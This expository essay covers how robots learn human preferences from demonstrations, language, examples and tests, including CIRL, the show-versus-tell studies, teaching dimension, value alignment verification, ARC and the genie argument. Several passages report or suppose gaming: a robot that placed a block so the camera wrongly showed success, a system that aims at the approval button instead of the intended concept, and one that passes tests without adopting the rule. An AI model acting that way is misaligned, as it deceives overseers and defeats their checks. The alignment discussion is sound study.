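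*Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues proposed in 2016, makes teaching part of the model. The person and the machine play a game in which both receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching. In the cooperative version, the person may act less efficiently to help the machine learn the reward function.

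For example, suppose the used china cup is on the far side of the table, and reaching for it lowers the person's reward by 1 unit. Suppose also that using the right rule instead of a wrong one adds 3 units at each later table. If the person picks up the used paper cup, the robot has to guess the rule and is right a third of the time. If they store the china cup, the robot's best guess is the right rule. Storing the china cup therefore raises the expected reward by 2/3 × 3 = 2 units at each later table, which outweighs the 1 unit lost even if there is only one more table.

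It is less clear how often people do this. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (Yu, Goodman and Mu, 2023) cites work by Mark Ho and others to the effect that human teachers choose examples with the student's knowledge in mind. But people in the experiments described below mostly taught by doing the task as well as they could.

### Sentences, corrections and demonstrations as choices

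A person clearing a table chooses one way of doing it over many others. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend this idea to almost anything a person does around a robot. They treat each act as a choice from a set of options C, many of which the robot never sees. A *grounding function* ψ then translates each option into robot behaviour, so that the reward function can score it:

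P(c | R) = exp(β · E[R(ψ(c))]) / Σ exp(β · E[R(ψ(c′))])

The E stands for an average, which is needed because an option such as a sentence may fit several behaviours. Suppose the robot is carrying the letter to the bin and the person intervenes.

| What the person does | What else they could have done | Robot behaviour it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the robot how to clear the table | Clear it in any other way | The same behaviour |
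| Says "don't put the letter in the bin" | Say something else | Any behaviour that fits the sentence, all equally likely |
| Pushes the arm away from the bin | Push it by a different amount or in another direction | The planned movement, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Switches the robot off | Leave it on | Stopping where it is |
| Picks one of two plans on a screen | Pick the other plan | The chosen plan |

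What an act reveals about a person's wishes depends on what else the person could have done. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room with a rug in it. Demonstrating a path around the rug shows that the person wants the robot to avoid the rug and reach the far side, since they could have demonstrated a path that ended somewhere else. If the person instead pushes the robot off the rug, the robot learns nothing about the destination, because every path a push could produce ends in the same place.

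Switching off the robot, for example, can convey a lot even though it isn't a message. Suppose throwing the letter away has a reward of −1 if the person wants the letter and +1 if they don't, stopping has a reward of 0, and β is 2. The person would switch the robot off with probability 0.88 if they wanted the letter and 0.12 if they didn't. If both possibilities were equally likely at first, the robot should now be 88% sure that the person wants the letter.

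The same calculation makes silence informative, because the person could have switched the robot off and didn't. If they say nothing while it throws away three similar letters, the odds that they don't want such letters rise to about 400 to 1. But if they were in another room, they never made a choice, and the robot has become almost certain without any evidence. Jeon and colleagues warn that this makes a hidden set of options risky, and that a robot with a wrong model of the person may end up with a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

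Jeon and colleagues describe their model, when applied to sentences, as equivalent to Rational Speech Acts. The structure is the same, but speakers in the version set out earlier want the listener to identify what they have in mind, and they never say anything false of it. Speakers in Jeon and colleagues' model want the robot to act well, so they might say something false if it would lead to good behaviour.

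When the robot has several pieces of evidence, the model multiplies their probabilities, which is correct only if the pieces are independent given the reward function. Suppose the person mistakes a clean paper cup for a used one, throws it away, and says "that one's used". If the act and the sentence each multiply the odds for some rule by 7.4, together they multiply the odds by about 55. But both came from the same mistake, so the sentence should have barely changed the odds.

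A robot that has all these channels in one model can calculate which kind of feedback would be most informative and ask for it. In the environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were best at the start, when the robot knew little, and comparisons between two behaviours were better later, for fine-tuning. This makes sense because a choice between two options conveys at most one bit, while a demonstration picks out one behaviour from a huge number. Jeon and colleagues also suggest that the person's choice of channel is itself evidence. Someone who hits the off switch when they could have said "a bit to the left" probably thinks the robot is about to do something bad.

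### Experiments that compare showing with telling

A sentence and a demonstration are both choices in the formula, but people may find one easier to produce or understand than the other. Three studies have compared the two directly.

Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, paired people as teachers and learners in an online game. The learner had eight seconds to steer a robot and collect objects worth between −10 and +10 points. Circles had positive values, squares had negative values, and triangles were worth zero. Colour determined how many points a circle or square was worth. The learner could see the shapes and colours but not the points. After each of ten rounds, the teacher either sent chat messages or replayed the round while the learner watched.

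All the teachers could see how many points each object was worth, but only half could also see its shape and colour. The others shared less of the learner's view, so they couldn't say "collect the pink circles". The results cover 164 pairs and 111 people who played alone.

| Teaching | Did the teacher see shapes and colours? | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| None, but the player saw the points | – | 168 |
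| Demonstration | No | 105 |
| Chat | Yes | 100 |
| Demonstration | Yes | 98 |
| Chat | No | 59 |
| None, and the player saw only shapes and colours | – | 59 |

Chat and demonstration worked equally well when teachers and learners saw the same things. When they didn't, demonstration worked as well as before, but chat was no better than having no teacher. Teachers who couldn't see the colours wrote things like "top left corner is the best", which helped little in the next round because the objects had moved.

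Demonstrations and language also taught learners different things. Sumers and colleagues used the last three rounds to estimate how much each learner valued each shape, colour and combination. Learners who watched demonstrations more often learned that circles are good. Only learners whose teachers could write about colours and shapes gave enough weight to the most valuable combination, such as pink circles. Demonstrations seem to have conveyed a broader but less precise version of the values.

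In a later study, *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) varied the difficulty of what people had to teach. The objects now came in two colours and two shapes, either filled or hollow, which made eight kinds, each worth +1 or −1. The simplest rules, such as "blue is good", depended on one feature, while harder ones combined features, as in "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes". After ten rounds, the learners had to give the value of all eight kinds.

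In the first experiment, which 208 pairs finished, language worked better than demonstration overall, and its advantage grew as the rules got harder. The published regression implies that the odds of a correct answer were about 1.2 times as high with language as with demonstration for the simplest rules, and about 3.6 times as high for the hardest. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to settle on a rule that was too simple. For example, they might conclude that all triangles were good if the teacher collected mostly triangles.

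The second experiment, with 284 pairs, hid the features from half the teachers and left out the hardest rules. As in 2020, hiding the features hurt teachers who used language much more than those who used demonstrations. Language still had enough capacity in principle, since one teacher who couldn't see the features described the value of every object in every round, but most found this too laborious. With the harder rules, teachers who gave demonstrations thought the game was easy, while their learners thought it was hard.

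The demonstrations were mostly just good play. In the second experiment, 1,078 of 1,430 earned the highest possible score. In 2020, demonstrations didn't count towards the teachers' score, so teachers could have collected a single object to draw attention to it. The researchers found no clear sign that they did this, and the teachers' scores didn't differ significantly from those of people who saw the points and played alone. So a robot that assumed an ordinary user was choosing examples carefully would often be wrong.

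People come to these games with a language they already share. To see what happens without one, Yu and colleagues used pairs of neural networks that had to develop their own code. The task resembled the mushroom game, with n colours worth between −6 and +6 and n shapes worth between −3 and +3. In each round, the student network picked one of three objects. The teacher network knew the values and sent either a message of up to ten arbitrary symbols or two examples of good choices. The researchers trained the networks on 80% of the possible ways to assign values and tested them on the rest.

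Demonstrations worked better than messages with three colours and three shapes, but messages worked better with four, five or six of each, and demonstrations got steadily worse as the number grew. Yu and colleagues had picked the numbers of symbols and examples at which performance levelled off, and they found the same pattern with other lengths. Demonstrations that the teacher chose worked better than random ones, and two chosen demonstrations worked about as well as more.

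Messages also worked better than demonstrations when the teacher was badly trained. When the networks had been trained on only 5% of the possible value assignments, students who received demonstrations did no better than chance, while those who received messages still did well above chance. The teachers in that condition used only two different messages, so each must have covered many value assignments and probably meant something like "red and blue are good" instead of giving exact numbers.

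### Whether the results conflict

These findings are consistent, although demonstration holds up better in the first study and language does better in most comparisons in the other two. The first study varied what the teacher could see, and it mainly found that language fails when the two sides don't share the features that matter. The 2023 experiments found the same. When both sides could see the features, demonstration didn't outperform language in either study.

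The human studies had different results when the teacher could see everything. Chat and demonstration did equally well in the 2020 study, but language did clearly better on hard rules in the 2023 study. This may be because the studies measured learning differently. The 2020 study counted points, and a learner who knew only that circles are good could earn many of them. Learners in the 2023 study had to give the value of every kind of object, so a rough idea of the rule wasn't enough.

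The disagreement is about easy tasks, where people taught the simplest rules at least as well with words as by demonstration, although Yu and colleagues predict that demonstration is better. Their prediction is limited to cases without an established language, and people who can say "blue is good" don't have to invent a code first.

The networks' result may also be an artefact of training. With three colours and three shapes, there are only 3! × 3! = 36 ways to assign the values, so the networks trained on about 29. The students who received messages did well on those 29 and worse on the rest, which suggests the code was partly memorised. With four colours and four shapes, there are 576 assignments, and this gap disappeared.

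Whether language or demonstration works better for a robot therefore depends a lot on whether it can recognise the features that people talk about. "Throw away the used things" is an efficient message to a robot that can tell a used cup from a clean one. If it can't, showing it a few cups may work better, although it will have to work out what they have in common. None of these studies covers physical skills such as pouring or folding. Sumers and colleagues note that people teach such skills by demonstration even when they have a large specialised vocabulary.

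Demonstration also helps people remember instructions, an advantage that probably doesn't carry over to machines, since a robot can store a sentence word for word. In *Exploring the effects of demonstration and enactment in facilitating recall of instructions*, participants remembered 62% of the actions and their objects after a demonstration and 48% after verbal instructions. *Action-Based Encoding Improves Instruction Following in Children and Adolescents* reviews similar findings in children and adults.

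### Systems that combine both channels

Sumers and colleagues suggested in 2020 that teachers should first demonstrate the general behaviour, then correct the details in words. Researchers usually give recent robots demonstrations and language together, hoping that each will clarify what the other leaves unclear.

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee past a table, a laptop and a person. If someone guides the arm in a curve around the laptop, they may want it to avoid the laptop, stay close to the person, or move in curves. If they say only "stay away", the words don't specify what to avoid. Together, the curve and the words suggest that the arm should stay away from the laptop.

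The method has three steps:

1. If the instruction is vague, a language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and proposes a clearer instruction.
2. A language model marks which of the 19 numbers that describe the scene matter for that instruction. For "stay away from the laptop", these are the positions of the laptop and the robot's hand.
3. The system learns a reward function that explains the demonstrations. During training, it randomly changes the numbers that shouldn't matter and penalises the reward function if its output changes.

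The shortest path serves as the alternative the person turned down, which is the same idea as the set of options in Jeon and colleagues' model. Because the third step applies a penalty instead of deleting the unmarked numbers, the reward function can still learn from the demonstrations that the laptop's position matters if the language model wrongly leaves it out.

Hwang and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that also learned from instructions and demonstrations but didn't mark what was relevant. They measured how often the learned reward function preferred the better of two movements. The new method did up to 15% better, and the earlier one needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to reach a comparable level. On a real robot arm, with 1,200 demonstrations by two experts, the new method reduced the gap between the chosen movements and the best available ones by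 44.8%. With perfect marks instead of the language model's, it reduced the gap by 59.4%.

These figures show that it helps to use language to decide what a demonstration is about. They don't measure how much adding language to demonstrations helps, since both methods had access to language.

Hwang and colleagues tested vague instructions separately. Some left out the object ("stay close") and others left out what to do about it ("table"). The proposed instructions included the right one 76.4% of the time. With three objects and two possible wishes about each, a random guess would be right a third of the time for the first kind and half the time for the second, or about 42% overall, so the demonstrations helped a lot. With the clearer instructions, the share of marked numbers that mattered rose from 53% to 71%, but the share of important numbers that the model marked fell slightly, from 91%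 to 88%, presumably because a wrong guess about the object leads it to mark the wrong things.

These were easy cases in some ways. A program generated the vague instructions, only one thing mattered at a time, and the robot knew the positions of all the objects. A real user might say "careful" while avoiding a laptop, a sleeping cat and a wet patch on the floor all at once.

*RoboDemo* (Ma, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses demonstrations for a different purpose, to supply details that an instruction leaves out. For example, "place the object on the plate" doesn't specify the initial layout, the direction of approach or how the gripper should hold the object. The robot therefore receives a video of the task along with the instruction. It keeps a fixed memory of the video and another of its own progress, which it updates as it acts. The two are separate because the video shows how the task should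 go but not whether the robot has just dropped something.

The system succeeded in 90.7% of attempts on a simulated benchmark and 73.3% across three household tasks with a real robot. Neither figure is a gain over language alone. The more revealing result is that success rates were nearly the same with two different sources of video. The rate was 89.5% with videos of people doing the task, and 90.0% when software instead picked a robot video from its training collection to match the instruction and the starting scene.

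In the second case, the person contributed only the instruction, so the robot can't have learned anything more from the video about what that person wanted. It could only learn one way that such tasks usually go, which informs its prior. That was evidently enough for this benchmark, where success means completing the task, but someone who wants their cups stacked in an unusual way would have to show the robot themselves or describe it in words.

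## Simple problems as messages and as tests

Besides demonstrating a whole job, a person can give the robot one small problem at a time, such as where a single object goes. The problem is a message about the rule if the person supplies the answer, and a test of whether the robot has understood the rule if the robot has to supply it.

Take two objects that weren't on the table before:

| Object | Paper rule | Used rule | Cup rule |
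|---|---|---|---|
| Clean paper plate | throw away | store | store |
| Used steel fork | store | throw away | store |

Each rule gives a different pair of answers, so these two problems can serve as either a message or a test. Someone with the paper rule in mind can show the robot that the plate goes in the bin and the fork in storage, which fits only that rule. Or they can ask the robot where it would put each object and check whether its answers match.

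This test works only if the three rules are the only ones the robot could have. Suppose the plate is white. A robot that throws away white things that are not steel would also bin the plate and store the fork, so it would pass the test for the paper rule but later throw away the white china.

### Programming by example

In *programming by example*, a person gives software a few inputs and the output they want for each, and the software looks for a program that turns each input into its output. People do something similar with a language model when they put several solved cases in a prompt before the new one. Many rules usually fit the examples, so the learner needs a way to choose among them.

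*How to Design AIs That Understand What Humans Want* (Davey, 2017) describes a test by Long Ouyang in which people see A, AAA and AAAAA and are asked for the rule. They tend to answer that the number of As must be odd, because they notice that AA and AAAA are missing and assume the experimenter left them out on purpose. A literal program might answer "contains the letter A", which fits the examples just as well.

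Suppose the strings can have up to ten As. "Any number of As" allows ten strings and "an odd number of As" allows five. If someone picks three examples at random from the strings their rule allows, the chance of getting these three in this order is (1/10)³ for the first rule and (1/5)³ for the second. The examples multiply the odds in favor of the second rule by 8. A program that only checks whether each rule fits the examples would not change the odds.

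### How many examples a rule needs

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, measured how many examples a helpful teacher needs. They start with a known class C of possible rules. A *teaching sequence* for a rule is a set of solved examples that fits that rule and no other in the class. The *teaching dimension* is the length of the shortest such sequence for whichever rule is hardest to teach:

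TD(C) = max over rules c in C of (length of the shortest teaching sequence for c)

*A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) shows that the same number applies to programming by example, where it is the fewest examples that can identify the correct program.

For the three rules and the six objects originally on the table, the teaching dimension is 1, since each rule has at least one object that singles it out. If the teacher has only the paper plate and the steel fork, the teaching dimension is 2, because the cup rule stores both objects and the teacher needs to show both to exclude the other rules.

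Now suppose the person wants to throw away one or none of the six objects, which makes seven possible rules. "Throw away only the letter" takes one example. "Throw away nothing" takes six, since any object the robot hasn't seen could be the exception. Goldman and Kearns prove that a teaching dimension is never larger than the number of rules minus one, which is six here. They also prove that when it is this large, removing a single rule from the class brings it down to 1. Here that rule is "throw away nothing". Unfortunately, people often want a rule without exceptions when a mistake would be serious.

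Some rules cannot be taught exactly with any finite number of examples. *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) notes an infinite class in which no rule has a finite teaching sequence. "Throw away newspapers more than t days old" has the same problem if t can be any number, because a slightly different t always fits the same examples. An error of an hour doesn't matter for newspapers, so a few examples are enough in practice.

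These numbers apply to a learner that takes the examples literally. *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning* (Zilles, Lange and colleagues, 2011) considers a learner that knows the teacher is trying to help. If the teacher shows that the letter stays, this learner can conclude from that example alone that everything stays, because a helpful teacher would have shown an object to throw away if there were one.

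They apply the same reasoning to rules that combine yes-or-no features. Suppose the features are paper, used, white and large. The person throws away two clean paper things, one small and coloured, the other large and white. The likely rule is "throw away clean paper things", because a helpful teacher would have varied any feature that didn't matter. "Throw away everything" and "throw away paper things" also fit the examples, but under either rule the teacher would have varied more features. Zilles and colleagues prove that two examples are enough for any rule of this kind, however many features there are. A literal learner may need 2ᵐ examples for m features, which is 16 for the four features here.

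The saving depends on the teacher choosing examples this way, and most people in the experiments with demonstrations didn't. Zilles and colleagues also mention that a human teacher may not represent a rule the way the machine does. The teacher might carefully vary colour and size without noticing that both objects were on the left.

According to *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015), the classic theory of teaching assumes a learner that keeps every rule consistent with the examples, but many modern machine learning systems choose one rule by balancing fit against a penalty, for instance on complexity. A teacher can't predict such a learner's choice by counting the rules that remain.

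### Tests that come with a guarantee

A teaching sequence becomes a test if the teacher hides the answers. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) looked for the shortest such test that would show whether a robot's behaviour fits a person's values. They compare it to a driving test that the person could give to any robot.

A robot is *exactly value aligned* in an environment if its behaviour is optimal under the person's reward function. It is ε-aligned if, for every starting state s,

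V*(s) − V_robot(s) ≤ ε

V*(s) is the highest possible expected total reward from state s, and V_robot(s) is the robot's expected total reward from s, both measured by the person's reward function. The robot is exactly aligned when ε = 0.

The guarantee needs two assumptions. The robot must be rational, meaning it always takes the actions that are best under its own reward function. That function must be a weighted sum of features that the person knows and uses too. The weights can differ from the person's as long as they lead to the right behaviour.

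To see how a short test can be enough, suppose the robot's reward is a × (letters saved) − b × (seconds spent), and storing a letter takes up to 10 seconds longer than binning it. The person wants every letter saved and otherwise wants the robot to be quick. Two questions will do:

- Would the robot spend 10 extra seconds to save a letter? If so, a > 10b.
- With nothing else at stake, would it finish sooner? If so, b > 0.

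Together, the answers imply that a > tb for any delay t up to 10 seconds, so the robot will save every letter on every such table, even though the person never learns a or b. The first question isn't enough by itself. A robot with a = −1 and b = −1 would pass it, since −1 is greater than −10, but would bin any letter that took less than a second to save.

Brown and colleagues give a similar example with a grid. The goal is worth +50, each ordinary square −1 and each water square −50. To verify any robot that meets the assumptions, it is enough to ask two questions about which of two routes it prefers. One checks that the robot prefers reaching the goal to crossing more ordinary squares, and the other that it prefers ordinary squares to water.

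The guarantee no longer holds if the person can only watch what the robot does and can't assume it is rational. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observations can then show that the robot is exactly aligned, because a robot that acts partly at random may happen to behave well each time. If a robot throws away a letter one time in 100, it has a 61% chance of passing 50 checks in a row. It takes about 300 checks to bring that chance below 5%.

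They also tested the method in a simple driving simulation, where the person's values had to be inferred from their choices between pairs of routes. With a simulated person, the best tests were 100% accurate, one with only six questions. A pilot study with real people's choices produced a test that was 72% accurate. That is far from a guarantee, and real driving involves much more than the simulation did.

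Brown and colleagues say their biggest assumption is that the person and the robot use the same features. They point to newer methods that let a robot detect when its features can't explain what a person does, so that it can ask about the missing one. This helps when the person's rule uses a feature the robot lacks. The robot that bins white things has the opposite problem, because its rule uses colour, which the person hasn't thought about.

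### Staying close to the examples

Another approach is to make the robot cautious about anything unlike the examples. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* calls for *conservative concept boundaries*, which are fairly simple but count as few things as possible as members of the category. Suppose a learner knows that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and that 4, 14 and 28 don't. At least four rules fit:

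| Rule | How many numbers it accepts | Simple? |
|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | Infinitely many | Yes |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | Yes |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7 | Yes |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | No, it is just a list |

A conservative learner would pick one of the two in the middle. It would accept 7 but reject 1,001, which is odd but far from any number it has seen.

Arbital also imagines an AI system that learns what a burrito is from 20 good ones. If it learned a conservative concept, it would make a 21st much like the others, and nobody would need to show it a poisonous burrito labelled as bad. Similarly, a robot that has seen three used paper cups go in the bin would conclude "throw away used paper cups" instead of "throw away paper things", so it wouldn't throw away a letter even if nobody had mentioned letters.

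However, what counts as cautious depends on which category the robot learns. With a conservative concept of "things to throw away", it will throw away very little, but with a conservative concept of "things to keep", it will keep very little and might put the letter in the bin. Someone has to tell the robot whether wrongly throwing things away is worse than wrongly keeping them.

One commenter on Arbital objected that a conservative system would be at a disadvantage against less cautious ones. They suggested that it consider everything "burrito" might mean and make whatever is most likely to be one. The reply was that if the good examples are fresh and the bad ones stale, the object that seems most certain to be a burrito may be "fresher" than any real burrito.

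The system could also notice that several simple rules fit and ask which one the person meant. In Arbital's example, all the pictures of camouflaged tanks were taken on sunny days and all the pictures of empty forest on cloudy ones, so a rule about tanks and a rule about the weather both fit. The table robot could ask about a white china cup, which it would store under the paper rule and throw away under the white rule. To ask, it would first have to come up with both rules.

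### Puzzles that people explained in words

So far, the person has known the rule and had to choose examples. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019, the solver gets the examples and has to find the rule. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver has to apply the same rule to a new grid.

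*Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines* (Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues, 2021) used ARC to compare examples with language. A "describer" saw the examples and wrote down what to do. A "builder" then had to draw the answer for a new grid using the description, without seeing the examples. The researchers discarded descriptions whose writers failed to solve the puzzle. They called the collection LARC, for "Language-complete ARC".

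For 354 of the 400 puzzles (88%), at least one of several descriptions allowed another person to draw the correct answer. Describers could read earlier successful descriptions of the same puzzle. On average, builders succeeded about half the time. So people could convey almost all of these rules in words, but individual descriptions often failed.

The researchers also classified 532 phrases from successful descriptions. Roughly equal numbers told the builder what to do, told the builder what kind of thing to look for (*framing*), and let the builder check the result (*validation*). Describers also restated steps in other words. A description with validation phrases contains a small test, because a builder whose grid doesn't match them knows that something has gone wrong.

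The researchers then gave the puzzles to *program synthesisers*, software that searches for a program to do a task. They wrote a small programming language for it with 103 basic operations and tested it on 183 puzzles that had a successful description:

| What the synthesiser received | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Description only | 1 of 183 |
| Examples only | 18 of 183 |
| Examples and description | 22 of 183 |

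The last result needed extra training on artificial pairs of sentences and programs. Without that training, adding the descriptions lowered the score from 18 to 16.

Examples helped more because the synthesiser could run each candidate program on them and reject those that gave the wrong grid. With only a description, it had no way to check a program. It also treated each sentence as a paraphrase of code, so framing and validation phrases misled it. In principle, framing could have helped a great deal by narrowing the choice of operations. There are 103⁵, or about 11.6 billion, possible sequences of five operations chosen from 103, but only 100,000 if they are chosen from ten.

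The best result was only 12%, and the best systems in a public competition at the time solved at most 20% of a separate set of puzzles. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) report in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* that by 2026 the strongest language models were close to the maximum score on the original version of ARC. They tested two smaller models on the same 400 puzzles. Qwen3.5-27B answered correctly 80.6% of the time, compared with 59.9% for people on their first attempt. GPT-OSS-120B scored between 25.0% and 72.3%, depending on how much it reasoned before answering. These models saw the examples, so the scores don't show how well they would do with the LARC descriptions alone.

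### Right answers and the rules behind them

A machine that solves these puzzles might not follow the same rules as people. Every good rule produces the right grid, so LeGris and colleagues studied wrong answers, which reveal more about a solver's rule because a particular wrong grid often comes from a particular mistake.

The researchers started with a correct program for each puzzle and had a language model propose changes to as many as eight lines. They kept a changed program only if it produced the same wrong grid as the solver, allowing a difference of one or two cells in larger grids. After setting aside likely slips and copied grids, they could explain 49% of people's errors and 51% to 63% of the machines' errors this way.

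In one puzzle, the solver should colour the least common shape red and the others blue. The most common wrong answer fits a program that colours the rightmost shape red, which works for the first two examples but not the third. Mistakes like this, in which the solver makes the right kind of change to the grid but bases it on the wrong feature, were the most frequent kind for both people and machines. The programs behind both groups' errors also tended to be simpler than the correct ones.

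People and machines had trouble with different puzzles, though. People's success rates on the puzzles correlated with the machines' at only 0.30 to 0.34, while the machines' correlated with one another at 0.49 to 0.82. A statistical classifier could often tell the programs behind human errors from those behind machine errors, but not reliably when the machine was more accurate than people.

So the machines make similar kinds of mistakes, but probably search for rules somewhat differently. LeGris and colleagues point out that correct answers alone reveal little about how a solver found them, and their method covers only wrong ones. Even a wrong answer usually doesn't settle which rule the solver used, since the median number of programs that explained it was two. When the researchers planted mistakes in programs, their method almost always found a program that gave the same wrong grid, but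 it was the one they had altered only about two thirds of the time.

A correct answer is better evidence of which rule a solver followed when the rules people have already thought of give different answers on that grid. For example, if the least common shape is on the left, a solver that colours it red can't be following the rule "colour the rightmost shape red". It is still unknown whether machines use the same rules as people on ARC, but people could test this one rival rule at a time.

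### The rule for generalising

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, doubts that examples can convey what people want. He argues in *Alignment as Translation* that people want things like trees and cats, while a machine's model of the world may use quite different categories. Examples don't solve this, he says, because the machine also needs a rule for generalising from them, and the right rule is itself a human idea that the person has to convey.

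He compares the situation to teaching English to Korean speakers by pointing at trees and saying "tree", when none of them know this is a language lesson. If the teacher could convey just "please learn this language", the students would learn the rest from plenty of examples, but the teacher can't use the lesson to convey that request.

The logical point is correct. If every way of sorting objects into "bin" and "store" is equally likely, then however many examples the robot has seen, half of the rules that fit them put the next object in "bin" and half put it in "store". The examples give no information about the next object unless some rules are more likely than others.

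But the person doesn't have to supply that something if the machine already has it. People can learn words from one another by pointing, presumably because they already divide the world up in similar ways. Wentworth accepts this, and thinks some machine architectures would probably divide it up similarly too, but he doubted that anyone would produce such a machine by training on a lot of data.

A prior learned from human text seems to help a lot. "Paper", "used" and "cup" are everyday words, but few people have reason to write about white things that aren't steel. Suppose a language model therefore considers the paper rule 1,000 times as likely as the white rule. The plate and the fork fit both rules equally well, so the odds are still 1,000 to 1 afterwards, and the white china is spared because of the prior rather than the examples.

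The rise in ARC scores supports this. With only a few examples for each puzzle, the strongest models now nearly always generalise as the puzzle's author intended. But the puzzles and many solutions have been public for years and may be in the training data, which weakens this evidence. Chollet also designed the puzzles around basic ideas that people share, such as objects that hold together and move. In their comparison, LeGris and colleagues found that 6.7% of the Qwen3.5-27B errors they could explain came from rules that fitted every example but didn't give the answer the puzzle's author intended for the new grid.

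Text helps less when the wrong rule is also easy to put into words. In a scenario from Arbital, one person holds objects up to a camera and another presses a button whenever the object is a strawberry. A machine trained on this could learn "strawberries" or "whatever makes that person press the button". Both rules fit every example, and both are ordinary human ideas.

A commenter there reports that something like this happened to a real robot. Researchers had trained it to recognise when a block was in a slot, then to put the block there. It placed the block far from the slot, in a position where the camera images made it look as if it were inside. The researchers fixed this by also giving the robot the positions of its joints. That worked because they could see the mistake and knew which measurement would expose it.

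Wentworth makes a related point about asking a machine for help with translation. "What would you say if you wanted to convey this?" and "what should I say if I want to convey this?" usually get the same answer, so a person may not notice that the machine has taken one for the other. His objection therefore seems largely answered for the question of which categories people use, and much less so for the question of what the machine should do with them. (A machine can also learn exactly the right rule and pass every test without adopting it as its goal.)

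### From easy problems to hard ones

People can check a robot's answer about a paper plate at a glance, but they may want to rely on it for jobs they can't check. In theory, testing it on easy problems can be enough. Brown and colleagues prove that observing a rational robot's complete behaviour in two specially built environments can verify ε-alignment in infinitely many others. The other environments can differ in the available actions and their effects, but they must have the same states and reward function. The test works because the robot's reward function is the same in every environment, but whether that is true of a learned system is one of the things the person is trying to find out.

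Without such an assumption, passing 300 ordinary problems mostly shows that the robot does well on ordinary problems. If it makes a terrible mistake once in 10,000 tasks, it has a 97% chance of getting through all 300 without one. A commenter on Arbital raised the same worry about toy models that seem to learn a concept perfectly. The test problems may be just like the training problems and so leave out the part that matters most.

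The ARC errors give a more specific reason for caution: when people answered wrongly, they seemed to simplify the correct rule more if its program was longer. The statistical model of LeGris and colleagues predicts that the program behind an error is 5.8% shorter than the correct program when the correct program has 7 lines, and 15.7% shorter when it has 28. A rule that is too simple may give the same answers as the intended rule on easy problems but different answers on harder ones.

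One commenter on *Alignment as Translation* was more hopeful and proposed starting with slow, reversible tasks that people can check, fixing what goes wrong, and gradually extending the machine's freedom. They guessed that making actions slow and reversible would remove about 95% of the problems, and that the resulting system could help people build one that removes 99%. Wentworth answered that most of the value and most of the risk lie in the remaining cases, which rarely come up in testing. He argued that someone using a 95% accurate dictionary can't tell from the dictionary itself which entries are wrong.

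That depends on how people find the errors. If they wait for a rare failure to turn up, Wentworth is probably right. But people can choose test problems deliberately, and a problem that is easy to check can still expose a particular wrong rule. Asking the robot about one white china cup would reveal that it throws away white things, while asking about 300 more paper plates never would.

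## Understanding an instruction and acting on it

A robot that stores the white china cup when asked to follow the paper rule evidently knows the rule well enough to apply it. It may still do something else later, like the robot at the start that understood its instruction but threw the letter away. A robot also has to *adopt* what it has understood, meaning that its idea of what the person wants determines what it does.

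### The genie argument

Some people have argued that adoption takes care of itself. If a machine is too stupid to understand "do what I really want", they say, it is too stupid to be dangerous, and if it does understand, it will do as it is told. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, objected that the machine might understand and not care. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, quotes the central passage of his essay. The argument has four steps:

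1. A system far more intelligent than people could work out what they mean by a request such as "fulfil my values".
2. Being able to work something out doesn't make it a goal.
3. The system's goals come from criteria that programmers wrote into an earlier, weaker version, when they didn't fully understand human values themselves.
4. As the system improves itself, it judges each change by those criteria, so the programmers' mistakes survive even after it can recognise them.

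The programmers could tell the early version to switch to the right values once it is clever enough to understand them. But they would have to turn "the right values" into criteria that the early version could use, and any mistake in those criteria would carry over too. Bensinger claims that someone has to work out how to build a machine that cares what people intend before the machine becomes powerful, since the finished machine can't help write the early version. He doesn't claim that this is impossible.

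Barnett argues that Bensinger's slogan "the genie knows but doesn't care" describes a genie that is completely devoted to its objective but doesn't care what the programmers had in mind when they wrote it. The passage he quotes supports this reading. The slogan sounds as though the genie understands an order and refuses it, which is nearly the opposite. Likewise, a robot whose objective is an empty table isn't disobeying anything when it throws away the letter.

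Step 2 is hard to deny. MIRI's research agenda gave the example of people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and see no reason to give up contraceptives. Step 3 is weaker, because it assumes that programmers set the goal before the system understands much. Language models first learn from a huge amount of human text, and developers then train them to follow instructions, so the training can use ideas the model already has. One critic of the essay thought "doesn't care" should have been "might not care", which seems right. The four steps show that understanding doesn't guarantee adoption, but not how often adoption fails.

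### Aiming at a concept the system already has

Arbital's *Goal-concept identification* reduces the problem to a small request, "give me a strawberry, and not a fake plastic strawberry either". It sets aside all other failures, such as the system robbing someone to get the strawberry, and assumes that people have a good enough idea of what a strawberry is.

A concept, in this account, sorts states of the world into those that count and those that don't. It becomes a *goal concept* when a system tries to bring about a state that counts. Let c(w) be 1 if Sally has an edible strawberry in world w, and 0 if she doesn't. A system that is satisfied with a good enough plan looks for an action a with

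P(c(w) = 1 | a) ≥ t

where t might be 0.95. A capable system also has concepts of plastic strawberries, of things people call strawberries, and of whatever makes the person press the approval button. It needs all of them to predict what will happen around it, and having them doesn't determine which one takes the place of c. Wentworth's objection to teaching by example was about whether the machine can tell which concept the person means. Here the machine may know exactly which one they mean and still aim at another.

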